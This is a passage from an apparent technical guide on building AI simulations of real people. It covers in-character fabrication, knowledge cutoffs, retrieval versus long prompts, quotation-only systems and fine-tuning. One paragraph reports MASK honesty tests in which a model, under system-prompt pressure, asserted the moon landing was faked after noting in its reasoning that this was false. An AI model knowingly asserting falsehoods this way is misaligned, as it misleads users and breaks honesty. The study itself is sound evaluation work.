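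The role-play scoring may also produce part of the trade-off by itself. A reply gets 3 points if GPT-4.1 strongly prefers it to the baseline, 1 if it slightly prefers it, half a point for a tie and nothing for a loss, however bad. A model that ties every time averages 0.5, while one that wins strongly half the time and loses badly the other half averages 1.5. This rewards risk-taking, so the top-scoring models are likely to be ones that take risks. Models that make more claims per reply will also give the judge more to object to, even if each claim is just as reliable. Wu and colleagues attribute the extra hallucinations to "aggressive response strategies" and longer reasoning.

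Wu and colleagues also found that every model did better with established characters than with synthesized ones, and the gap was usually wider for models that reason. In English, DeepSeek-R1 scored 45 for established characters and 26 for synthesized ones, while GPT-4o scored 25 and 24. The researchers suggest that reasoning draws more on what the model already knows about a character than on the details in the prompt. If that holds for real people, a model that simulates Lincoln well may be a poor choice for simulating a retired botanist whose life is known only from a box of letters. The model might also rely on Lincoln's popular image when the letters in the prompt contradict it.

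All the models in *FURINA* date from 2025 or earlier, and later evidence on the trade-off is indirect. On factual questions, at least, more knowledge doesn't have to come with more errors. Claude Fable 5.2 gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's tests of honesty under pressure suggest the opposite. They use the MASK benchmark, which establishes what a model believes and then tests whether it will say otherwise under pressure from a user or a system prompt (the builder's standing instructions). Mythos 5.1 gave way more often than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt called for it, the model would write that the moon landing was faked, after noting in its reasoning that this was false but the request seemed "low-harm".

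A model simulating someone who denied the moon landing should deny it too. But builders usually describe the simulated person in the system prompt, and a model that readily asserts falsehoods to suit such a prompt may just as readily invent a childhood for that person. MASK doesn't test this, but it does show that a newer and more capable model can be easier to prompt into contradicting the answers it gives to neutral questions.

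### What a factual score cannot predict

A model that gives wrong answers to 4% of factual questions could fabricate far more than 4% of what it says in a person's name, and neither AA-Omniscience nor PersonQA gives any way to estimate how much. The questions in these tests have published answers, while a simulation also has to deal with opinions the person never expressed and events nobody recorded. In the tests, the model answers as an assistant, which can normally reply "I don't know", whereas a simulated person would be expected to remember their own wedding. The scores also don't measure whether the model attributes the right views to the right person. In the rerun of Renze's memoir, GPT-5.4 produced no corroborated scene without the corpus, even though it was OpenAI's most factual model at the time.

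Bad results on factual tests predict how a model will do in character better than good results do. If a model gets the person's university wrong when asked as an assistant, telling it to speak as that person gives it no new information about where they studied. A builder can therefore reasonably use factual tests to rule models out, but has to test the remaining models in character to choose among them.

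The simplest way to test whether playing a part makes a model invent more is to ask the same model each question twice, once about the person and once in character. For the imaginary botanist Clara Venn, the builder might ask "What did Venn's first lecturer say about mosses?" and then "What did your first lecturer say about mosses?" The corpus should contain no answer, so that the model should abstain both times. If playing the part made no difference, then whenever the model invented an answer to only one version, it would be equally likely to be either one. Ten such questions in which the model abstained as an assistant and invented in character, with none the other way round, would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tests. A builder who tests several models may find that the one with the best factual score is not the one that changes least in character, and the second property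 matters more for a simulation.

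## Writing the instructions: how playing a part leads to invention

If a model outputs "I don't know" as an assistant but invents an answer in character, the first thing to change is the instruction that set up the character. Typical instructions require the model to stay in character whatever happens, and don't cover questions nobody can answer.

### Why staying in character favours invention

Sturgeon and colleagues used a prompt of this kind for their simulated Darwin. It described his manner and the limits of his knowledge, and included the line "Never break character." Claude Sonnet 4 followed the prompt to write sample answers for training another model. When asked about a smell that reminded him of a place, Claude answered as Darwin that the damp odour of tropical vegetation took him back to the forests of Brazil, and that a warm greenhouse could still bring back the memory.

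The real Darwin visited Brazil on the *Beagle* and had a hothouse at home. But the prompt contained no such memory, and the answer gives his age as 22 when he first saw those forests, although he had turned 23 about two weeks before the ship reached Brazil. The answer is fine as a sample of Darwin's manner, but a museum that displayed it would be attributing an unsupported memory to him.

A model playing Darwin can hardly reply that no record of such a memory exists. It could stay in character by saying "I don't remember," but that is also a claim about Darwin for which the model has no source. To answer honestly, the model has to step out of character, which the prompt forbids.

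Some prompts call for invention more directly. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) told models to share wisdom that only the character would possess. This is harmless for a fictional character, such as the vampire in their study. But knowledge that only a real person had isn't in the record, so the model can follow the instruction only by making something up. A prompt in Wu and colleagues' FURINA study asks for warmth and emotional depth, which probably also encourages invention, because vivid details are an easy way to supply both.

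The conflict is milder when the person could not have known the answer. Darwin knew nothing about DNA, so a model playing him can decline to answer a question about it and stay both truthful and in character. Most tests of role-play and knowledge use this easier case, and models often fail even these.

### Recognising a limit and answering anyway

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models fail because they don't recognise what a character couldn't know, or because they recognise it and answer anyway. Each model answered two kinds of question in separate runs. In one run, a model playing Shakespeare had to answer yes or no to "Do you know what a smartphone is?" In the other, it got a multiple-choice question, "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?", whose five options included "I cannot answer that question". Other pairs were about modern people and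 fictional characters, and one asked who taught Beth Harmon, the heroine of *The Queen's Gambit*, to play chess.

| Model | Abstained | Recognised the limit but answered | Missed the limit and answered | Recognised the limit (yes-or-no questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.9% | 72.1% | 8.9% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | 50.3% | 4.5% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64.4% | 33.6% | 2.0% | 94.0% |
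| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 52.0% | 10.5% | 94.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.1% | 37.4% | 21.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.5% | 24.7% | 15.8% | 62.6% |

In all six models, most wrong answers came after the model had recognised the limit in the other run. Telling a model what the person could not have known is therefore not enough, because the model often has that information already.

The two newest models did much better on modern objects than on modern names. GPT-5.5 recognised the limit but answered anyway on 4.5% of questions about things like smartphones, compared with 87.8% of questions about people and characters. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 6.8% and 55.6%.

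Han and colleagues attribute many of these failures to facts that the model has learned and doesn't suppress. To check this, they took the cases where a model had recognised the limit but picked the true answer, and repeated the question with the model playing the other character. GPT-5.5, now playing figures like Beth Harmon, got 510 of 519 right. But this explanation covers only a small part of GPT-4o's failures. The published rates imply that GPT-4o recognised the limit and answered anyway about 571 times in the questions about people and characters. It picked the true answer in only 60 of those cases and a false one in the other 510 or so. For anyone simulating a real person, a false answer is a worse failure than a leaked true fact. The false options may have seemed more in character than a refusal, because they were written to sound like a reply from the person addressed and the prompt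 asked for the answer the character "would most likely provide".

Only half of the 40 characters in CHARM are real. These questions went to the 20 that Han and colleagues class as historical. That class is meant for characters from before 1900 but also includes the film boxer Rocky Balboa. Ten of the 20 are real people, including Shakespeare, Confucius and Queen Victoria, and the paper gives no separate results for those ten. The correct response to every multiple-choice question was to abstain, so a model that abstained every time would have scored 100%.

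An earlier study, *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025), used only real people. It had models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked them to name American presidents. For presidents after the figure's death, Llama 3.1 8B abstained 18.7% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%, while two other models almost never did. Some abstentions still included an answer. When asked about the 46th president, a simulated Marie Curie said that she didn't know, then invented a conversation with Pierre Curie: "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden."

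These models are small or old by late-2026 standards, and the instruction to output only the answer probably made them less likely to abstain. But the Curie reply shows what can happen when a model responds to both demands at once.

### What the model treats as true while it plays Darwin

A probe by Sturgeon and colleagues suggests that the model doesn't lose track of modern knowledge when it plays Darwin, which makes these failures harder to explain. To build the probe, they gave a model 800 true and 800 false statements and recorded its activations, the numbers inside its layers, at the last token of each statement. They then fitted a classifier that weights those numbers to give a score for truth.

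Role-play might shift the scores of all false statements, so the study included a control. For each persona, it compared two sets of 120 statements on matched topics, all false by modern knowledge. The first set contained errors the person probably believed, such as the view among Darwin's contemporaries that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and the second contained errors the person would have rejected, such as the idea that the Sun goes round the Earth. Ten of the 15 personas were real people, and the other five were types such as an Athenian chronicler.

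If $\Delta$ is the change in the average score when the model takes on the part, the measure is

$$\Delta_{\text{believed}}-\Delta_{\text{rejected}}.$$

Scores generally fell during role-play, but they fell less for the errors the person believed. In Llama 3.3 70B this difference was 0.86 with a prompt and 0.93 after fine-tuning, on the probe's raw scale, and it was positive for all 15 personas. So the model distinguishes the falsehoods that belong to the character from other falsehoods, but it doesn't come to treat them as true. On the scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1, the believed errors scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.86 for true statements the person accepted.

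The researchers also inserted statements into the fine-tuned model's side of the conversation, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It defended the person's true beliefs 64.9% of the time and their false ones only 14.2%. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues' summary of the work, the simulated Darwin asserts that the aether fills all of space. When challenged, he says he "ought not to have spoken with such certainty", since he is no physicist. The model stays in character, but it has now given Darwin an unsourced assertion and an unsourced retraction. A more intensive method, training the model on a written account of the character's outlook, raised the defence of false beliefs to 62%.

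A probe like this may detect how plausible a statement is rather than whether the model believes it, and it can't detect whether Darwin made the statement. Still, the results suggest that an instruction can change a model's answers without making it forget anything. The model has both modern knowledge and a sense of the character's views, and the instruction affects which it reports. A user's doubt also affects the answer, so a builder should include challenges like "Are you sure?" in the test questions.

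### Drift over a hundred rounds

Even a good instruction has less effect as a conversation gets longer. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters in conversations of over 100 rounds with a scripted user. Half of the conversations were interviews about the character, and half were made up of ordinary requests, such as for a recipe. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the model the same test questions at each point.

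A judge model scored how well the replies matched the character's background and style, and whether they avoided references to being an AI. All three scores fell over time, and they fell further in conversations about ordinary tasks. The models' personality scores also moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no assigned character. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished replies given in character from replies given without one. The largest models also drifted, though less than smaller ones.

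It is unclear whether drift makes a model invent more, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not count fabricated statements. A model that returns to its default behaviour may admit ignorance more often, but it may also stop observing the date in its instructions, and a reader can't tell where the change happened. Conversations of this length are very rare, so most users would see only the earlier part of the decline. A cautious builder can repeat the instruction with each question or start a new conversation for each topic, although the study tested neither remedy.

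### Choosing the wording

The safest change is to have the model speak about the person in the third person. A narrator can naturally say "Nothing in the letters shows what Venn thought", which would be absurd coming from Venn. Bai and colleagues' study offers some direct support, as Llama 3.1 8B gave the right year of death 91% of the time when asked about a figure and 84% when playing that figure. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared "You are", "Think of" and an interview format across five models. The interview format produced fewer stereotypes and brought survey answers closer to real opinion. But the personas were demographic groups, and nobody checked for invented statements, so the result doesn't settle which format is best for a named individual.

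Permission to abstain helps only modestly. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports tests of search agents on questions that their sources couldn't answer. An instruction to abstain raised the abstention rate from 24.4% to 32.3% for three models, and from 1.4% to 17.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. These agents were answering factual questions as themselves, with no character to maintain.

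Making the model consider the limit just before it answers may work better. When Han and colleagues put the yes-or-no question and the multiple-choice question in the same conversation, GPT-4o's abstention rate for modern people and characters rose from 10.4% to 80.6%. They warn that the model may just have been staying consistent with its earlier "No". That wouldn't matter much to someone building a simulation, unless the model also began to refuse questions it could answer. They didn't test whether it did.

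Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did test both sides in *Staying In Character*, using characters from eight novels. They gave each character only the scenes and facts it could have known, and told the model to say in the character's voice when these didn't support an answer. The model correctly refused 81.2% of the questions outside the character's knowledge and correctly answered 68.1% of the others. With the same facts but no limit on which character could use them, correct refusals fell to 49.8%, so the instruction explains only part of the refusal rate. Refusing in the character's voice also suits fictional characters better than real people. Inspector Lestrade doesn't know what happened in a room he never entered, but a real person probably did know the name of their first schoolteacher, even if the model wasn't given it.

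Setting a cutoff date for the simulated person's knowledge works well for direct questions. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models to ignore everything after a given date. This worked about 82.5% of the time when the question was about a later fact, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model given a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, without accounting for the pandemic that delayed them. Two reasoning models did better on these indirect questions, succeeding about 50% and 70% of the time.

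*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by having the model first restate its date in a sentence, then recall a relevant fact with its year. On 900 historical events, Llama 3.3 70B's success rate rose from 72.0% to 89.5%. Adding "Let's think step by step" also helped on the historical events, but it cut GPT-4o's success rate on the indirect questions from 50.5% to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. Both studies set a date for an AI rather than for a person.

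A date also doesn't specify what the person believed at the time. The simulated Lincoln of 1847 argued for wartime powers that the real one opposed. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of giving models context about characters whose values change over a book. In all six models tested, the best context was an outline of the character's development up to the chapter in question. It scored 2.2 to 8.4 points out of 100 higher than the next best, which included summaries and retrieved passages. Four of the five test books are novels, and the fifth is Benjamin Franklin's autobiography. A builder could write a similar outline from dated letters, with a source for each change of view.

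Projected statements need a label that the reader can't miss. Asking the model to "express uncertainty" probably won't produce one. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) reports that 63 of 72 responses to ambiguous social situations used words like "maybe" but still built the whole answer around one interpretation. A simulation could do the same with a guess about someone's opinion. It is better to require a fixed opening, such as "Venn would probably", followed by the evidence for the guess. None of these studies tested such a rule in a simulation.

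There is also little evidence on telling a model to challenge false premises. CHARM's smartphone questions test whether a model rejects an obviously false premise, such as Shakespeare owning a phone, and the newer models mostly passed. But "Why did you leave Kew?" is much harder for a model to reject if the person was a botanist who never worked there but plausibly could have. The instruction should therefore tell the model to check each premise against the documents rather than rely on whether it sounds plausible.

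### Two instructions for Clara Venn

Suppose the documents on the imaginary botanist Clara Venn end in 1998. They show that Venn studied at Glasgow, but not who first suggested mosses as a subject. In a letter of 1991, Venn tells a student never to name a moss without a microscope. A weak instruction might read:

> You are Clara Venn, the celebrated botanist. Answer every question warmly and in detail, drawing on your memories and opinions. Never break character or admit that you are an AI.

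A better one would be:

> Answer questions about the botanist Clara Venn from the documents supplied, which end in 1998. Write in the third person. Begin by stating that date and naming any relevant documents. Attribute a statement, event or opinion to Venn only if a document supports it. If the documents don't answer the question, say so. If asked for an opinion they don't settle, begin with "Venn would probably" and give the evidence. If a question assumes something the documents don't support, point this out first. Do not invent people, conversations or memories.

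A visitor asks who got Venn interested in mosses and what Venn thinks of phone apps that identify them. Under the weak instruction, the model might answer: "Old Dr Murray at Glasgow told me nobody would ever pay me to look at moss, and I took it as a dare. As for those apps, I've tried a dozen, and they only know the common species." The model has invented the lecturer, his remark and the claim to have tried a dozen apps. Only Glasgow comes from the record.

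Under the better instruction, the answer might be: "The documents don't show who first interested Venn in mosses. They end in 1998, before phone apps, but Venn would probably have distrusted the apps, having told a student in a 1991 letter never to name a moss without a microscope." The visitor learns less about Venn's character but can check every claim except the one marked as a guess.

Both answers are invented examples, and a real model would sometimes disobey the better instruction too. The builder should test both versions on the same questions, including some the documents do answer, to see whether the stricter wording makes the model refuse too often. If the project needs Venn to speak in the first person, one compromise is to keep that voice for statements with a source and have a narrator point out gaps and offer any guesses.

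## Supplying the person's own words: long prompts and retrieval

The better instruction for Clara Venn told the model to answer from the documents supplied, so the builder has to decide what to supply. A few folders of letters may fit in the prompt whole, but a public figure can leave hundreds of hours of interviews, and the builder has to select from them. One option is to use a search to pick passages for each question. Another is to put a long run of dated material in the prompt and rely on the model to find the relevant parts.

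### How retrieval works, step by step

A search needs text, but many archives consist of scanned pages. *The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Theodore Roosevelt built on about 300,000 records at his presidential library. On a test sample, the chosen transcription model got about one word in ten wrong, and handwriting caused most of the errors. Archivists correct the transcriptions against the page images, because any remaining error becomes part of the record the simulation quotes.

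The builder then cuts the text into passages. Qian (2025), in *Investigating Conversational Access to Historical Content*, built a search prototype on Ronald Reagan's papers with 300-word passages, each overlapping the previous one by 150 words, so that a sentence at the edge of one passage appears with its context in another. Each passage should be labeled with its date, source and speaker, since a sentence like "I disagreed with him about that" is useless without them.

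An embedding model turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. It does the same to the user's question. The search then scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=\frac{\mathbf{e}_q\cdot\mathbf{e}_p}{\lVert\mathbf{e}_q\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_p\rVert}.$$

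Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "What first drew you to mosses?" becomes (0.8, 0.6), a letter about a childhood walk becomes (0.6, 0.8), and a bill for microscope slides becomes (−0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the letter scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the bill scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The search returns the highest-scoring passages. Some systems also match exact words, which helps with names, or use a second model to reread the best candidates and improve their order.

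The software puts the chosen passages in the prompt with the instruction and the question, and the model then answers. The Digital Orientalist's *Voices from the Past* (2025) describes a classroom version in which a simulated Sun Yat-sen receives passages from Sun's speeches, essays and letters before answering a question about the 1911 Revolution. Even with the passages, the model can add a detail from its training data or make up a plausible one.

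The last step is therefore to check each claim in the answer against its supposed source passage. The builder can then delete any claim that no passage supports, or label it as a guess.

A long prompt needs no search. The builder puts in hundreds of dated interview answers in order, and the model has all of them available for every question. This takes more computation, because the model has to process all the answers each time, but it avoids the risk that a search will miss a relevant passage.

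### The InterviewSim comparison

InterviewSim, from researchers at Salesforce, is the largest test of these methods on real people. Its full corpus contains 671,424 question-answer pairs from 23,536 interview transcripts, covering 1,000 public figures and 11,464 hours of interviews. For the main comparison, Li and colleagues selected 100 people with more than 1,000 pairs each in their older interviews. GPT-4.1 then answered 30,355 questions from the newer interviews, using eight different prompts.

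The simplest prompt gave only the person's name. One added a short profile, and another added a longer extract from Wikipedia. Three supplied 100, 500 or 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from interviews in date order, and one supplied the 100 pairs whose questions most resembled the new question. The last combined 50 retrieved pairs with 50 recent ones. The table gives the share of answers that contradicted known facts, according to each of three judges.

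| What the prompt added | Approximate length in tokens | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the name | 50 | 7.1% | 19.9% | 16.3% |
| Wikipedia profile | 200–500 | 6.3% | 20.1% | 16.2% |
| Wikipedia extract | 2,500 | 5.7% | 18.6% | 16.6% |
| 100 pairs in date order | 10,000 | 6.1% | 16.2% | 13.8% |
| 500 pairs in date order | 45,000 | 5.7% | 12.7% | 10.8% |
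| 1,000 pairs in date order | 90,000 | 5.7% | 12.4% | 10.4% |
| 100 retrieved pairs | 10,000 | 6.3% | 14.9% | 12.6% |
| 50 retrieved and 50 recent pairs | 10,000 | 5.8% | 14.3% | 12.5% |

With Claude as judge, retrieval removed about a quarter of the contradictions and 1,000 pairs removed more than a third. Results with Gemini as judge showed the same pattern. With GPT-4o as judge, every method had a contradiction rate between 5.7% and 7.1%, and the gain from retrieval was small enough to be chance. A Wikipedia extract also did as well as 90,000 tokens of interviews. Results from only two of the three judges therefore support supplying interviews to reduce contradictions, although 1,000 pairs did slightly better than retrieval with all three. Going from 500 pairs to 1,000 made no significant difference with any judge, so a builder can probably use 500 and save half the cost.

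The relevance of the supplied material matters as well as the amount. The judges also rated how closely each answer matched the person's real one, on a scale from 1 to 5. With GPT-4o as judge, answers based on ten retrieved pairs scored 3.46, while those based on 100 random pairs scored 3.38.

None of these ratings is high. The best averages were 3.5 with GPT-4o, 3.0 with Gemini and 2.6 with Claude, and the judges' instructions define a 3 as some overlap with key information missing. Even a simulation given a thousand of someone's answers usually fails to reproduce the substance of the next one, so its projected statements need a label however much material it is given.

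The results also depend on having a rich record. Li and colleagues ran three of the methods on all 1,000 people, including the 900 outside the main comparison, who averaged only 437 pairs each. Across the whole group, 8.5% of answers contradicted the facts whether the model was given 100 pairs in date order or a short Wikipedia profile.

GPT-4.1 is well behind the models of late 2026, and the study tried no other model with these eight prompts. The basic instruction only told the model to speak as the person and answer as they would. It didn't tell the model to rely on the interviews or to abstain when they lacked an answer. The figures therefore show the effect of supplying material alone, and a stricter instruction might lower them.

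### Why long prompts kept facts and retrieval kept personality

The people in the main comparison had an average of 1,375 question-and-answer pairs available for building their simulations, so a prompt with 1,000 pairs contained most of the record, while a retrieved set of 100 contained about 7%. The search also compared the new question only with earlier questions, not with their answers. If a person mentioned two daughters while answering a question about a favourite holiday, a search for "Do you have children?" could easily miss that answer, but the long prompt would probably include it.

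The order reversed for personality. When Gemini rated how well the simulation's traits matched the person's, retrieval scored 84.0%, the name alone 79.4%, and 1,000 pairs 69.8%. Claude's ratings were 75.6% for retrieval and 70.2% for 1,000 pairs, while GPT-4o's ratings did not differ significantly.

The study doesn't establish why the long prompt scored lower on personality. Retrieved pairs give the model close examples to imitate, taken from the person's answers to similar questions, whereas a long prompt mixes those few examples in with hundreds of others. The scoring may also contribute. The judge's instructions list talkativeness and personal stories as signs of extraversion, so a simulation that kept closer to the record and told fewer stories could look less like an outgoing person. If so, part of the lower score would result from inventing less. A builder who needs accuracy is better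 off keeping the longer prompt despite the lower personality score.

Questions about age, education and other aspects of social identity produced the most contradictions because, as Li and colleagues explain, they require precise recall of unambiguous details. Such questions also make up only 3.8% of the corpus, compared with 61.3% for life stories, so the simulation has little material to draw on. Some details also change over time, so a simulation given only the older interviews may state someone's former job or marital status and contradict the newer interviews.

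Contradictions are easier to avoid on questions about motives and values, because a vague answer rarely conflicts with anything. The low contradiction rate on these questions therefore doesn't prove that the simulation got people's values right. In one published example, a simulation with retrieval said "if you don't get it, you're probably not my people", the opposite of a belief the real person had stated.

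### What the right documents can't fix

Even a large corpus of a person's words may lack the facts needed to answer a question. DaCosta (2025), in *Speaking with the Past*, built a simulation of the surgeon Joseph Lister and found that his own writings covered his style and medical views but not his personal life. A biography filled part of that gap, though it gave the biographer's account rather than Lister's. *Is He Extroverted?* (2026) recommends asking first which facts about the person a question requires and whether the builder has them.

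Retrieval helped least when the corpus held little relevant material. When Li and colleagues divided the test questions by how closely they resembled earlier ones, retrieval lowered Claude's contradiction figure by 9.8 percentage points for the most familiar quarter but by only 1.3 for the most novel. According to GPT-4o, retrieval slightly raised contradictions on the most novel questions. Renze's rerun of the memoir failed in a related way, because excerpts from the record gave many unsupported scenes a real setting.

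The search may also return the wrong passage. A tester of Qian's Reagan prototype asked about a person with a common first name, and the results concerned somebody else in Reagan's cabinet. A simulation that wrote its answer from those passages could have presented Reagan's opinion of one colleague as his opinion of another, and cited a genuine document for it. Irrelevant results are common even in orderly collections. In *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026), researchers read the top five passages that a search of scientific papers returned for each of 20 queries, and judged 53 of the 100 irrelevant.

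A retrieved passage can be relevant and genuine but out of date. Reagan campaigned for the Democrat Harry Truman in 1948 and became a Republican in 1962, so a search for his opinion of the Democratic Party could return a sincere passage from either period. Ranking passages by similarity of meaning ignores when he said them. The builder has to set a date for the simulation, exclude later passages, and tell the model which of the remaining passages take precedence. Putting the interviews in date order helps only if the model uses the dates.

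The hardest error to catch is a false claim made by combining two true passages. Suppose one of Venn's letters says that she spent the summer of 1987 in Norway, and another says that she discovered a new moss in 1987. The simulation answers, "I discovered a new moss in Norway in 1987", but Venn found it in Wales that November. The answer could cite both letters as sources, and both are genuine.

Checking claim by claim can miss this error if the checker splits the sentence badly. "Venn was in Norway in 1987" and "Venn discovered a moss in 1987" are both supported, but the link between them is false. To catch the error, the checker has to write out "Venn discovered the moss in Norway" as a separate claim and look for a single passage that supports it. Causal claims need the same check, because one letter about a quarrel and another about a resignation do not show that the quarrel led to the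 resignation.

### Answering only in stored words

The surest way to prevent invented sentences is to use software that writes none of its own. USC Shoah Foundation's *What is Dimensions in Testimony?* describes a system that answers visitors' questions with pre-recorded video of Holocaust survivors and other witnesses to genocide. Gamber (2025), in *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs*, reports that more than a dozen museums use the recordings, which can answer well over 1,000 questions. The speaker said every word, but the software can still play the wrong clip, which would make a true statement look like the answer to a question the speaker never heard. The method also requires a living person willing to sit for the interviews.

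For someone who left only documents, a program can copy passages from them. Recski and colleagues trained a small model to label each token of a passage as evidence or not, and the system displays the stretches labelled as evidence. It can't misquote because it generates no text of its own. Their title calls the method "hallucination-free", which is fair for the wording, but choosing the right words remained difficult. They scored each system by F1, which combines the share of selected words that belong in the answer with the share of the answer's words that the system found. The small model scored 53.6 out of 100 and the best large language model 48.7. The test used research papers, and letters could be easier or harder.

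If a language model types out a quotation itself, the builder needs to check it afterwards with an exact text search. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested models that drafted education plans and quoted parents from a transcript. DeepSeek-V3.2's quotations matched the transcript exactly 95.0% of the time, GPT-5.4's 46.9% and Gemini 3 Flash's 40.6%. Ignoring punctuation raised both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to 59.4%. The test had only ten transcripts, and the models may have interpreted the instruction about quoting differently. Still, a model's general ability evidently did not predict how accurately it would quote.

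Qian's prototype gives quotation-only answers for a historical figure. It searches 8,147 public papers, 2,902 diary entries and 247 interviews with reporters, then returns the stored sentence that best answers the question. Four experts on libraries, archives and museums tried it and were generally positive, though together they asked only six or so questions.

Stored sentences can be hard to understand. A simulated Reagan asked about sport might reply that "Coach Mac, now in his 90s", still helps the football coach at Eureka. Few visitors would know who Coach Mac was or that Eureka was Reagan's college, and "now" refers to when Reagan wrote the letter containing the sentence. Qian proposes rewriting such sentences to include the missing facts, so that the simulated Reagan explains that he graduated from Eureka in 1932 and stayed close to it all his life. The result is easier to follow but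 no longer what Reagan wrote. A caption outside the quotation marks could explain the same things without changing his words.

### Requiring a citation for every claim

A citation rule lets the model write in its own words but requires it to cite a source for each claim. *ArchiveLens* (2026), a system for asking questions about historical maps, uses a prompt that requires a map sheet's identifier immediately after every factual claim. According to the paper, this ensures that a reader can trace every piece of information to the original map.

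The rule makes checking much faster, because the reader knows where to look. But a prompt can't guarantee that the model will follow the rule, or that the cited sheet supports the claim. A citation might support only the setting of an anecdote. If Venn "remembers" a lecturer's insult at Glasgow and cites a university transcript, the transcript proves only that she studied there. Software can confirm that a cited document exists, but somebody still has to compare the claim with the passage.

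The citation must also lead back to the original text. *Cognitively-Inspired Episodic Memory Architectures for Accurate and Efficient Character AI* (2025) describes a simulation of Vincent van Gogh that retrieves from 1,774 first-person memories, which the builders derived from biography and letters. Such memories suit a conversation better than raw documents. But if the rewriting added a feeling or a detail, an answer could match its retrieved memory and still have no basis in anything Van Gogh wrote.

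### Refusing when the search finds nothing

A program can set a minimum similarity score and refuse any question that falls below it before the model writes anything. In the InterviewSim data, the closest earlier question scored below 0.59 for half of the test questions. With a minimum of 0.59, the program would refuse half of what real interviewers asked, including many questions that the corpus could answer in different words. A lower minimum would let through more questions that resemble an earlier one but aren't answered by it. For example, "Who taught you at Glasgow?" is close to "Did you enjoy Glasgow?", but the answer to the second may not name a teacher. It is safer to use the score as a first filter and then check whether the retrieved passages contain an answer.

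DaCosta's simulation of Lister, a version of GPT-4o with retrieval, is one of the few archive-based simulations with a published test of refusals. DaCosta asked it the same 14 questions in five sessions. Three concerned things Lister could not have known, such as penicillin and a modern anaesthetic, and the simulation consistently denied knowing about them. In one session it added that Lister would regard such drugs with "reverent admiration", but marked this as a projection with the words "if I may speak conjecturally".

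The simulated Lister made small errors elsewhere. He referred to "those minute organisms now known as microbes", as if speaking from a later time, and volunteered details about his parents when asked for his date of birth. DaCosta wrote the questions and was the only person to rate the answers. The refusal questions were also easy, so they don't show whether the simulation would admit that the documents contain no record of a conversation Lister might really have had.

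Another approach lets the user choose between answers based on the record and guesses. *Mubeen AI* (2025), which presents an Arabic language model, describes a mode limited to sources, in which a historical figure asked about artificial intelligence replies that no knowledge of it has reached them. A separate mode applies the figure's methods and outlook to present-day issues. The user therefore knows which kind of statement to expect, although an answer copied out of the second mode would lose that warning.

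### Theodore Roosevelt on social media

The Roosevelt exhibit tries to answer modern questions through historical parallels, so that it neither refuses nor invents an answer. When a visitor asks about social media, for example, one model picks the related theme of reaching the public directly and chooses one of 108 prepared stories about Roosevelt. The system then searches the archive for evidence and finds passages about his use of the presidency as a "bully pulpit". A second model writes the reply, in which Roosevelt says that the newspapers were his bully pulpit and that he learned to speak to the people over the heads of the party bosses.

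Wang and colleagues say that this method lets Roosevelt discuss present-day topics without inventing facts. The passages support what the reply says about the presidency and the press, but the comparison with social media comes from the model that picked the story. A different story could have led to a different opinion. Roosevelt also attacked sensational journalism, most famously in his "muck-rake" speech of 1906, and a reply based on that speech would probably have been much less friendly. We can't tell from the record which parallel he would have drawn.

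Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even a reply grounded in this way is something "that the historical figure never spoke". They also leave open how faithful the replies are and how often they contain anachronisms. The exhibit engaged nearly 5,000 visitors during its first two weeks in July 2026, but nobody has yet compared a sample of its answers with the sources.

Such checking is difficult during a conversation because replies must come quickly. Roosevelt starts speaking an average of 2.8 seconds after the visitor finishes, while the model is still writing the rest of the reply. Another model reviews his lines for safety, but by default it doesn't block them, because the designers don't want him to fall silent. A text simulation can wait for a full check, and a spoken one could at least save its answers for later checking and show the source of each on a screen, with the comparison to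 social media labelled as a guess.

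## Fine-tuning on the person's words

With retrieval or a long prompt, the builder has to supply the person's words with every question. After fine-tuning, the model can answer in the person's manner when the prompt gives only a name, but it no longer has the text of what the person said to refer to.

### What the training changes

The builder first turns the interviews or letters into pairs, each with a question and the person's real answer. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of the real answers more probable, as in pretraining. Whatever the model retains from the answers is spread through its weights and mixed with what it learned in pretraining.

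Adjusting every weight in a large model is expensive. A cheaper method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which, as *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) explains, freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices alongside them. If $W_0$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

$$W=W_0+BA.$$

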